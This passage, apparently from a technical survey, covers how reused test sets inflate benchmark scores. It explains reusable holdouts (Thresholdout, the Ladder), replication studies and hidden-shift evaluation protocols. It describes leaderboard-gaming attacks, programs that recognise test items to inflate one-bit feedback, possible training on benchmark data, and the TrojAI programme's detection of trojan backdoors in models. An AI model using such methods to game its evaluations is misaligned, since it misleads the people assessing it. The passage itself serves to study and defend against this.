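Let τ be the largest error the maintainers will accept, β the acceptable probability of failure, and m the maximum number of queries. Dwork and colleagues set T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). Let a_i be the answer to query φ_i, and let Z_i be the number of queries up to that point whose training score differs from the true score by more than τ/2. If the holdout is large enough, then

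Pr[ for some i ≤ m, Z_i < B and |a_i − P[φ_i]| ≥ τ ] ≤ β

In plain words, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until the developer has submitted B queries that overfit the training set. The theorem places no restriction on how the developer chooses queries, so it covers deliberate attacks. "Large enough" means that n is of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{ B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

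The required holdout size n grows only with the logarithm of the total number of queries m, so m can be exponential in n. The number of overfitting queries can grow almost as fast as n².

The proof relies on *differential privacy*, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one item in its data changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Thresholdout satisfies this with ε = 2B/(σn), so more noise (σ) or a larger holdout (n) makes it more private, and a larger budget (B) makes it less private. Further calculations with the answers cannot increase ε.

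Privacy limits how much a developer can overfit to the holdout. Suppose the developer chooses a query φ after seeing earlier answers, and let x be an item in the holdout. If x were replaced with a new item from the same distribution, the choice of φ would not depend on x, so φ(x) would equal the true score on average. Privacy ensures that this replacement changes the probability of each possible choice of φ by a factor of at most e^ε. So with x in the holdout, the average of φ(x) is at most e^ε times the true score.

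For small ε, the expected inflation is at most about ε. A holdout of 100,000 items with σ = 0.01 and B = 10 gives ε = 0.02, so the expected inflation is at most about 2 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues use a stronger version of this argument that limits both the average error and the probability of a large error.

### Finding patterns in random data

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50 per cent accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and exceeded a minimum size in both sets, then built a classifier that combined the 500 best attributes by vote.

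With an ordinary holdout, this classifier scored over 63 per cent on both sets. By chance, each selected attribute leans towards the right answer by about 0.015 standard deviations on the holdout. The sum of 500 of them leans by √500 × 0.015, or about 0.34 standard deviations, so if the sum is normally distributed, it has the correct sign about 63 per cent of the time.

When the analyst could check correlations only through Thresholdout, the overfitting to the holdout essentially disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 0.04, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment shows the algorithm can work with settings the theorem doesn't cover.

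### The Ladder

A leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt use this to build a simpler algorithm, the Ladder. If a new submission's error on the test set is lower than the best so far by more than a step size η, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of 0.01 and a best error of 0.20, an error of 0.195 changes nothing, while an error of 0.183 moves the leaderboard to 0.18.

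The record error rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by at least η only about 1/η times. The leaderboard therefore gives developers only a short list of when the record changed and what it changed to. Few such lists are possible, so a moderately large test set can accurately score every model that could result from any of them.

With a suitable η, the published best score is within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of its true value after k submissions. No method can achieve an error below order √(log k / n), even if developers choose all their models in advance. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error under attack grows with √k rather than a power of log k.

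Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed step, in which a submission has to beat the best score so far by one standard error of the difference. They adapted the random-guess attack to this version, and it inflated the score no more than picking the best of k random lists would. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own. This result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors, but it can't show whether the Ladder protects against dishonest ones, because the contest had little overfitting to begin with.

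The Ladder's protection weakens when a benchmark has more than one ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that report several criteria and let users weight them as they like. A model that doesn't set a record under one weighting may set one under another, so the leaderboard reveals information more often. For a fixed number of criteria, the required number of test items still grows with log k. But once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, the requirement grows with √k, and the Ladder loses its advantage over answering every query.

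Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their entries were random rules for sending each question to one of two models, and the final entry combined the rules that the feedback had favoured. On average, this final entry came first on the reused test items but not on held-out ones in 48.5 per cent of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The figure was 95.2 per cent when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry dominated. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and it is an open question how often normal development causes the same problem.

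When a benchmark covers several shifts, separate scores for each are valuable, since an average over ten corruptions hid DeepAugment's weakness on covered images. But such detailed feedback also makes it easier to overfit the test set. One compromise is to rank entries on one shift at a time and not allow arbitrary weightings, so that the number of possible records grows only in proportion to the number of shifts. Another is to publish the full breakdown once, after submissions close.

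### Looser proofs than practice needs

The proofs cover the worst possible developer, and the constants in their bounds are large. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that the proven bounds are often no better than those from splitting the data into fresh pieces. In their simulations, however, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries with errors of at most 0.1 when it had more than 5,000 data points, even though the best proven bounds for it gave no useful guarantee at those sizes.

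Their remedy, Guess and Check, splits the data into two parts. Any method can use the first part to produce a guess with a margin of error, and the second part is used only to check that guess. If the guess passes, the developer receives it unchanged. If it fails, the developer receives a corrected answer, and later checks become stricter. Its guarantees were useful with about 2,000 or more data points, and allowed roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bounds for the same noisy answers.

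Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave even less feedback in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had AI agents develop models for eight datasets and told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. On every dataset, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. With at most 50 queries and seven improvements, the 95 per cent margins on the five classification tasks ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and the actual differences between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. This is encouraging for maintainers, because developers may have little need for numerical scores.

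*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports that a naively reused holdout failed in all 20 runs of an attack that made 8,000 queries on only 200 items. Ladder-style feedback, rounding and fresh subsamples each kept score inflation below the chosen limit. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that even one-bit feedback can inflate a final score if the submitted programs can recognize individual test items. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids reuse by freezing each candidate before collecting a new sample for it.

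### A holdout from one shift

Neither Dwork and colleagues nor Blum and Hardt consider benchmarks whose test conditions deliberately differ from training. The analysis from here on applies their results to that case, but is not theirs.

In Thresholdout's theorem, P is the distribution from which the maintainers drew the holdout. For the moved-coin benchmark, P is a distribution over levels with the coin in a random place. The theorem therefore guarantees that the reported score is close to the true score on *s\**. The difference between those two scores is the first term in the gap between a benchmark score and performance in the world. The theorem does not cover the second term, which is the difference between *s\** and the other shifts it stands for.

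An agent trained on moved-coin levels learns to collect moved coins, so Thresholdout will correctly report a high score for it. Adding noise or reducing the budget wouldn't change this. Differential privacy hides facts about individual items, but the coin's position is a fact about the whole distribution. An algorithm that hid facts about the whole distribution couldn't report a useful score.

Limiting the number of queries doesn't help much either, since 20 were enough to exploit the shift in Colored MNIST. Differentially private answers could still have led to the same choice of settings, because a little noise would not have hidden score differences of around 18 points.

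### How a deliberate shift uses up the budget

Thresholdout treats a gap between training and holdout scores as a sign of overfitting, but a shifted benchmark creates that gap by design. The theorem still holds because it allows any training set, but Z_i now counts nearly every entry that fails under the shift.

This can fail badly on VQA-CP, the benchmark with reversed answer frequencies. The standard model, which didn't exploit the reversal, scored 26 points lower under the shift than under training conditions. With a threshold of 0.04, reporting that gap would use one unit of budget. The model with the random-image penalty did gain by exploiting the reversal, but its gap was only 1.1 points, so reporting it would normally use no budget and the exploit would go undetected.

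With a budget of 10, ten ordinary models would close the benchmark. Raising the budget to 1,000 would take at least ten times as many holdout items, because the required number grows at least as fast as the square root of the budget.

Dwork and colleagues remark that the training set only supplies a first estimate of the score, and that any other source of estimates would do. The maintainers could therefore repair the scheme by publishing a second sample of shifted items and having Thresholdout compare the holdout with that sample instead of the training set. The standard model would score about 39 per cent on both, so it would use none of the budget. Only entries that developers had tuned to the particular public items would use it up.

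A drawback of the public sample is that it gives developers labelled data from *s\**. This hardly matters in CoinRun, since anyone can generate moved-coin levels. But where shifted items are expensive to collect, publishing them makes overfitting to the shift easier. Where the type of shift is secret, even a few public items could reveal it.

Another option needs no public sample. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes telling the developer only whether an entry passed. A failure then weakens the guarantee much less than a pass does, which suits a benchmark that most entries fail. If developers submit up to s entries and stop after k passes, and each unsound entry has a probability of at most p of passing, then the probability of any false pass is at most s^k × p.

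Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent, and the maintainers want to rule out entries whose true score on *s\** is 80 per cent or lower. They allow 1,000 entries and three passes, and accept a 5 per cent risk of any mistake. The chance of wrongly passing an entry on each test must then be at most p = 0.05/1,000³, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely the average of independent bounded numbers is to stray far from its expected value. By this inequality, about 1,190 test items are enough, compared with 150 for a single entry. Allowing a thousand entries makes the test set only about eight times larger, but the guarantee still covers only *s\**.

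### Treating shifts as the data points

The same mathematics can address the second term if the holdout consists of shifts instead of test items. Each data point is then a whole shift drawn from the population, φ gives the method's score on that shift, and P[φ] is the average score over the population. The theorems apply unchanged, but it is difficult to find enough shifts.

Suppose the maintainers want an error of at most τ = 0.1 with a failure probability of β = 0.05. For a method fixed in advance and scored once, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(2/β)/(2τ²), or about 184, independent shifts. One condition of a lemma in the proof for Thresholdout is n ≥ ln(6/β)/τ², or about 479 shifts. Another is n ≥ 2B/(στ), which requires many more shifts when the noise σ is small enough for accurate answers. The full theorem requires about 673,000 shifts, even for one query and a budget of one.

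| Procedure | Independent shifts that are enough |
|---|---|
| One score for a method fixed in advance | 184 |
| Thresholdout, the lemma's noise-free condition alone | 479 |
| One-bit Ladder, 50 queries and up to seven improvements | 1,104 |
| Thresholdout, full theorem with one query | 673,000 |

The third figure uses the bound that Bertran and colleagues prove for their one-bit feedback. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions. Even if they were independent draws from the population, Hoeffding's inequality would give a single score a margin of ±35 percentage points.

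These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a method scores either 0 or 1 on every shift. If scores varied between shifts with a standard deviation of 10 points, an ordinary confidence interval based on 15 independent shifts would be about plus or minus 5.5 points. But this interval assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, and it can miss a rare shift on which the method scores very poorly.

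A pass-or-fail test deals with rare collapses more directly. If a method fails on a share q of the population of shifts, it passes n independent shifts in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. Passing 29 out of 29 is therefore enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the method fails on less than 10 per cent of shifts. Passing 15 out of 15 only supports an upper limit of about 18 per cent. A well-funded benchmark could run this test on a few dozen shifts, but only if developers freeze their methods first and the maintainers use each shift once. A few dozen shifts are far too few for a reusable holdout to support many queries.

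Finding independent shifts may be harder than finding many shifts. Benchmark designers choose shifts they can think of and build, and these tend to come in families. Laugros and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's three types of noise overlap strongly, so a method that handles one will probably handle the others. If the scores on any two shifts have a correlation of ρ, an average over n shifts is only as precise as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, for example, 15 shifts would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Adding more shifts from the same families could never raise that figure above two, so designers gain more from a few dissimilar shifts than from hundreds of similar ones.

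## Fresh-sample replication: what new test items can reveal

A reusable holdout has to be in place before developers start submitting. Most public benchmarks never had one, and developers have tuned methods on their test items for years. Researchers can still check such a benchmark through *fresh-sample replication*, in which they collect new test items by the original procedure, score existing methods on them, and compare the new scores with the old. If developers overfitted to the old items, scores should fall on the new ones. If some overfitted more than others, the rankings should change too.

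### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best-known replications come from image classification. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, whose pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images sorted by keyword. The team traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords for each of the ten classes. The keywords matter because the most common one for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber", so a test set full of airliners would have tested something different.

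One researcher then followed the original student labellers' instruction sheet to choose about 9,000 candidates. A second researcher removed unclear pictures. The team drew about 2,000 images that matched the original keyword frequencies and removed near-duplicates of old pictures. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was final, so the choice of images could not depend on how any model performed.

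In 2019, Recht and colleagues did the same for ImageNet. They gathered Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals and paid Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels. The final test set had 10,000 images. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models, in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Old test | New test | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
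| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings hardly changed.

### Why Recht and colleagues did not blame test reuse

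Drops of this size look like overfitting to the sample. Recht and colleagues reject that explanation because of how the drops vary between models. Later models usually score higher, and their developers had more years of feedback from the test set. If reuse were the cause, these models should lose the most, and progress on the new images should flatten out. Instead, the scores follow straight lines:

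CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A slope above 1 means each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images are slightly harder because of small differences in how people chose and labelled them. If so, the replication introduced an unplanned distribution shift.

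Recht et al. (2019) made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images. The sets differed in *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that an image shows the labelled object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original's selection frequency, 3.2 points lower on the set of images that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the set of most frequently selected images. All the images had correct labels, so the sampling rule alone moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

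Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the slope argument. Test reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. That would not change the slope or the rankings, and only a truly random second sample could reveal the inflation.

### A statistical bias in the ImageNet replication

Images in the matched ImageNet set had about the same average selection frequency as the old ones (0.73 against 0.71), but models lost nearly 12 points of accuracy on them. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this loss to the matching itself.

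Recht and colleagues estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Unlike the new candidates from Flickr, ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both have an estimated frequency of 0.75, the Flickr estimate is therefore more likely to be too high and the ImageNet estimate too low. Matching images on these estimates pairs easier ImageNet images with harder Flickr ones.

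Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, so only new flips can reveal the difference. About half of the kept coins' new flips will be tails.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution for Flickr images and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution for ImageNet images. (Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1.) If n workers judge each image, the true frequencies in the matched set follow the mixture

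n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, about 29 per cent of the weight (4/14) is on the unfiltered Flickr distribution. The bias shrinks with more workers but never disappears.

Engstrom and colleagues then had about 40 workers judge each image again. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2 per cent and the new ones 80.7 per cent. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of that remainder could come from overfitting to the sample and some from other differences between the image sets.

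The correction supports the view that the new images were harder, but it weakens the argument from the slope. The corrected slope for ImageNet is 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer models' gains are no longer clearly larger on the new images than on the old ones. Still, a slope of about 1 means gains on the old test carried over in full, which is hard to reconcile with heavy overfitting by the later models.

### Random splits and direct measurement

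Kaggle competitions avoid the matching problem because the site splits each test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions. In the 34 that used accuracy as the score, most average differences between public and private scores were within 2 points, and they were positive about as often as negative. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap in the largest contests was only about a point. Five competitions had bigger gaps, but one had a split that was not fully random, and the other four had very little independent data. One of those four had a public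 test set of 90 items, and another had recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the site's data, also plots public and private scores over time, but it singles out the competitions with the largest gaps, so its plots do not show how common such gaps are.

The maintainers of a new benchmark can copy this design by setting aside a random part of the test items on the first day and scoring methods on it years later. This takes much less work than rebuilding a test set, and any drop in scores has fewer possible explanations.

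Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of test reuse directly. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets of images, signals and text. In each run they drew a new random split, trained 30 models with different settings, and picked the best one twice, once by its score on validation data and once by its score on the test set. Picking by test score gave a statistically significant advantage on every dataset. But in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset that they examined most closely, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods led to the same model almost half the time. Rankings barely changed when all developers tuned their models on the test set.

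Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless when everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly. Applying this advice to a misgeneralization benchmark would be risky. Their test data had the same distribution as their training data, so test scores added little information beyond validation scores. On Colored MNIST, where test scores also carried information about the shift, a similar number of queries did far more damage.

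### Language models that may have seen the questions

The developers in these studies adapted to the test set through its scores. Language models can be exposed to a public benchmark much more directly, because their training data may include the questions and answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for this exposure with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on the widely used GSM8k.

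People wrote the new problems without help from a language model. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, and checked the match in three ways. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

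The largest drop in accuracy on the new problems was 8 points, though an earlier version of the paper put it at 13. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

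Memorization explains only part of the loss. The rank correlation between a model's drop and the probability it assigned to the GSM8k test questions was 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned them a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this feedback leaked information about the test.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) replicated part of TruthfulQA, which safety researchers use to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. They wrote new questions about misconceptions and accepted the set only after it met four criteria. People could not tell old questions from new ones, a trained classifier could not either, the questions were similar in meaning, and models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets. Some of the 20 newer models scored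 as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5.

Haimes and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that any significant gap must come from the benchmark's influence on development. Two of the three older models had margins of error of 7 to 8 points, and all three were much weaker than GPT-4, so the new questions could be harder in a way that shows only in stronger models' scores. The replication also had to leave out TruthfulQA's adversarial questions, which its makers had selected with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. Designers who filter test items with a model should keep a copy of that model so that others can repeat the procedure.

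### A fresh VQA-CP test set

All of these replications try to keep the test conditions the same, so new items for a benchmark with a known shift have that same shift. VQA-CP, the benchmark that reverses answer frequencies between training and test, shows why this matters.

Suppose researchers collect new photographs and questions for VQA-CP, sort the questions by type and answer, and use only the groups that the original procedure assigned to the test set. No developer has seen these questions, and no model has trained on them.

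On a fresh test sample, the inverted random-answer baseline from *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* would still get about 83 per cent of the yes/no questions right, because it doesn't rely on particular test items. Rebuilding the training set as well would not change this, because the baseline would count the new training answers and invert their frequencies.

The replication might still detect some overfitting to the sample, since nearly all groups working on VQA-CP used its test set to choose their models. But steady scores and rankings would not be evidence that a method uses the photograph. Because the old and new items both come from *s\**, replication with the same recipe measures only the first term of the gap between a benchmark score and performance in the world. It cannot measure the second term, which includes overfitting to the shift.

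### Changing one part of the recipe

Researchers can start to measure the second term by deliberately changing the recipe. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did both kinds of replication in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Using one procedure throughout, they built a new test set from Wikipedia and three others from newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

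Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from scores on the old ones by only 1.5 points on average, so years of reusing the old questions had done little harm. The results were different for questions from the other sources.

| Source of the passages | Average drop, models | Average drop, people |
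|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Only the source text changed, so Miller and colleagues can attribute the drops to it. A replication that kept the source the same as well would have missed them. However, the drops do not measure overfitting to a shift, because SQuAD has no deliberate shift and all the models had trained on Wikipedia passages.

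AIR-BENCH 2024 tests whether models refuse harmful requests in 314 categories taken from laws and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) changed several parts of this benchmark at once. It replaced the prompts with more realistic requests written by language models, added an opening that appeals to authority to half of the test prompts, and introduced 21 new categories. The average score of 14 models on English prompts fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal).

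Naphade and colleagues attribute the drop to the new prompts being harder, but it was very uneven. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from fourth place to ninth, while Grok 4.3 fell from 0.74 to 0.72. If the new prompts were harder for every model, two models with similar scores should have been affected in similar ways. Kimi K2's developers may have trained it on requests that resembled the old prompts, or the model may be more easily swayed by appeals to authority. New prompts written by the 2024 recipe would help separate these explanations. If Kimi K2 still scored 0.81 on those, the cause would have to be something in the new recipe, not familiarity with the particular old prompts.

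### Using both kinds of replication

To measure both terms, researchers can score each method on the old items, on new items from the same recipe, and on new items from a changed recipe. They should collect the two new sets together, with the same workers and checks, so that the sets differ only in the intended change to the recipe. In the moved-coin example, the first new set would be unseen levels with moved coins, and the second could be levels with surplus keys.

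New items may also be harder, so researchers need a reference for how much scores would drop from difficulty alone. Methods finished before the benchmark came out are good references. Testing people on the new questions is a useful check that they are fair, but it cannot replace reference models. In a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, the new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for models were not noticeably harder for people.

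Subtracting the reference's drop from the method's drop is too crude, because the same increase in difficulty costs weak models more points than strong ones. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Each item has a difficulty, which varies across the test set according to a normal distribution, and each classifier has a skill. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the old and new accuracies are related by

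Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

The value of v is negative if the new items are harder on average, and u is 1 if difficulty varies equally in both sets. With u = 1 and v = −0.5, a model with 98 per cent accuracy loses 4 percentage points and a model with 85 per cent loses nearly 15. These drops are similar to those of the best and worst models on CIFAR-10.

The following invented scores, in per cent, show how to apply the formula with u = 1.

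| | Old items | New items, same recipe | New items, changed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method, older than the benchmark | 70 | 62 | 58 |
| Method built for the known shift | 90 | 84 | 64 |
| Expected for that method from difficulty alone | | 85.6 | 81.4 |

On the same-recipe items, the method built for the shift falls from 90 to 84, while the reference loses 8 points. According to the formula, the reference's drop corresponds to v = −0.22, and the same change in difficulty should take a method from 90 to 85.6, so about 1.6 points of the method's loss are overfitting to the sample. Simple subtraction would miss this overfitting because the method loses fewer points than the reference. On the changed-recipe items, the reference loses another 4 points, and the same change in difficulty should take the method from 84 to 81.4. The method scores 64, so about 17 points are overfitting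 to the shift.

Both estimates would be fragile with a single reference, so it is better to fit u and v to many reference methods and check how far the new method falls below their line. The estimate of 17 points also applies only to one changed recipe, and a different change might have given 5 points or 30. Researchers can add more recipes, but each one becomes a known shift as soon as they publish it.

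## Hidden-shift protocols: keeping the kind of test secret

A changed recipe can measure overfitting to the shift only if developers finished their methods before they learned of the change. A *hidden-shift protocol* ensures this by keeping the kind of shift secret until the methods are final. Most benchmarks with private test sets hide the test items but publish the kind of shift.

### Items, shifts and the rule that produces them

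The maintainers of a benchmark like the moved coin could keep three things secret: the test levels, the fact that the coin moves, and the rule they use to choose shifts. The rule might be, for example, to change the position, colour or number of one kind of object.

If only the levels are secret, a developer can generate other levels with moved coins and train on them. If the type of shift is secret but the rule that produces the shifts is public, the developer doesn't know whether to expect moved coins, recoloured coins or extra keys, but can train on all three. The agent could still fail on a change that the rule never produces, such as a level that runs from right to left. If the rule is secret too, developers can only guess or make their methods more general.

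Each kind of secrecy limits a different term of the gap between a benchmark score and performance in the world. Secret items limit overfitting to the sample. A secret type of shift prevents overfitting to the shift, because developers cannot fit their method to an *s\** they don't know. A secret rule limits the last term, the difference between the average over the designers' population of shifts and performance in the world. The rule is the designers' working version of that population, so developers who know it can train against it and raise the average without making the system more reliable in use.

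The type of shift is much easier to leak than the test items. A benchmark may have thousands of test levels, but a short sentence such as "the coin moves" is enough to reveal the shift, and a single leaked level could also reveal it.

### Private test sets with public shifts

Safety benchmarks for language models often keep only the prompts secret. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) sorts its prompts into public categories, such as insults and privacy, and keeps about three quarters of them private. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a larger benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, each set split evenly across the same 12 hazard categories. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set, provides the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. It also holds reserve prompts, prepared in advance,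 that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting on a fresh sample.

These precautions protect the first term well. But a developer can train on practice prompts of the same kind as the official ones, so a high official score is weak evidence of how the model will handle rewritten requests or agentic tasks.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test abstract reasoning rather than goals, but they have one of the longest records of secret testing. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The private set of ARC-AGI-1 had only 100 tasks, which stayed the same from 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that four competitions had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks, and each score could reveal a little about them.

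ARC-AGI-2 therefore has two hidden sets of 120 tasks. The organizers use the semi-private set for leaderboard scores during a competition and the private set for final scores, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Competition entries run without internet access on fixed hardware for at most 12 hours (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026).

Overfitting to the sample seems to be small for at least one strong solver. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.11 per cent on the public evaluation tasks, which the solver's developers used for tuning, and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private ones. It also presents a score of 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks as a fully blind test, but the test is less independent than that suggests, because the two benchmarks share a format and ARC-AGI-2's public training set includes tasks from ARC-AGI-1.

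The organizers nonetheless believe that leading models have overfitted both benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), their report on the next version, describes how this could happen without any leak. A model generates new tasks in the public format, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, any secret task of the same kind will resemble something the model has already trained on.

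Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning used ARC's standard code numbers for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on ARC data. The test doesn't show that Google trained on invented tasks, or how much the exposure raised the score.

### Running a hidden-shift test

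Much of the practical experience with secret tests comes from two American research programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran SAIL-ON from 2019 to 2023 to develop agents that cope with unannounced changes, or *novelties*, in their environment. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's methods and lessons. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran TrojAI, in which teams built detectors for *trojans*, hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model and sets off with a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes that programme in detail.

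First, someone other than the developers should design the shifts. In SAIL-ON, ten teams built agents and six ran evaluations, with a firewall between them. DARPA wanted the firewall because earlier researchers had often designed both the agent and its test, so the changes were not truly unexpected. Designers should also prepare several shifts and choose among them at random, instead of picking the one that hurts current methods most.

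Developers then need enough information to build a system that runs, but not enough to identify the shift. SAIL-ON published a list of eight types of novelty, with examples from chess such as a wider board, rooks and bishops that swap places, and captured pieces that later return. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, for which the evaluators released the simulator and an example novelty generator. They kept secret the generator they used for scoring and when in a series of games the change would come.

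Developers submit a final version of their system before anyone reveals the hidden shift. A trial run under ordinary conditions is useful at this point because a crash caused by a formatting error gives no information about generalization. The Monopoly evaluators held a trial period for this purpose, and TrojAI had separate servers where teams could debug their detectors on a few public models.

An independent custodian should run the test. In TrojAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran each detector on its own machines with no network access. Sending the sealed models to the teams would have been simpler, but it would have let them inspect the models and solve part of the problem by hand.

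The right amount of feedback depends on what the custodian is keeping secret. TrojAI teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and see their scores on the test models. That is reasonable when only the test items are secret, but when the type of shift is secret, a detailed score or even an error message could reveal it. It is safest to score every frozen method once and release nothing until all the results are in. Program logs need the same care, because a program that can read sealed test material can also copy it into its log.

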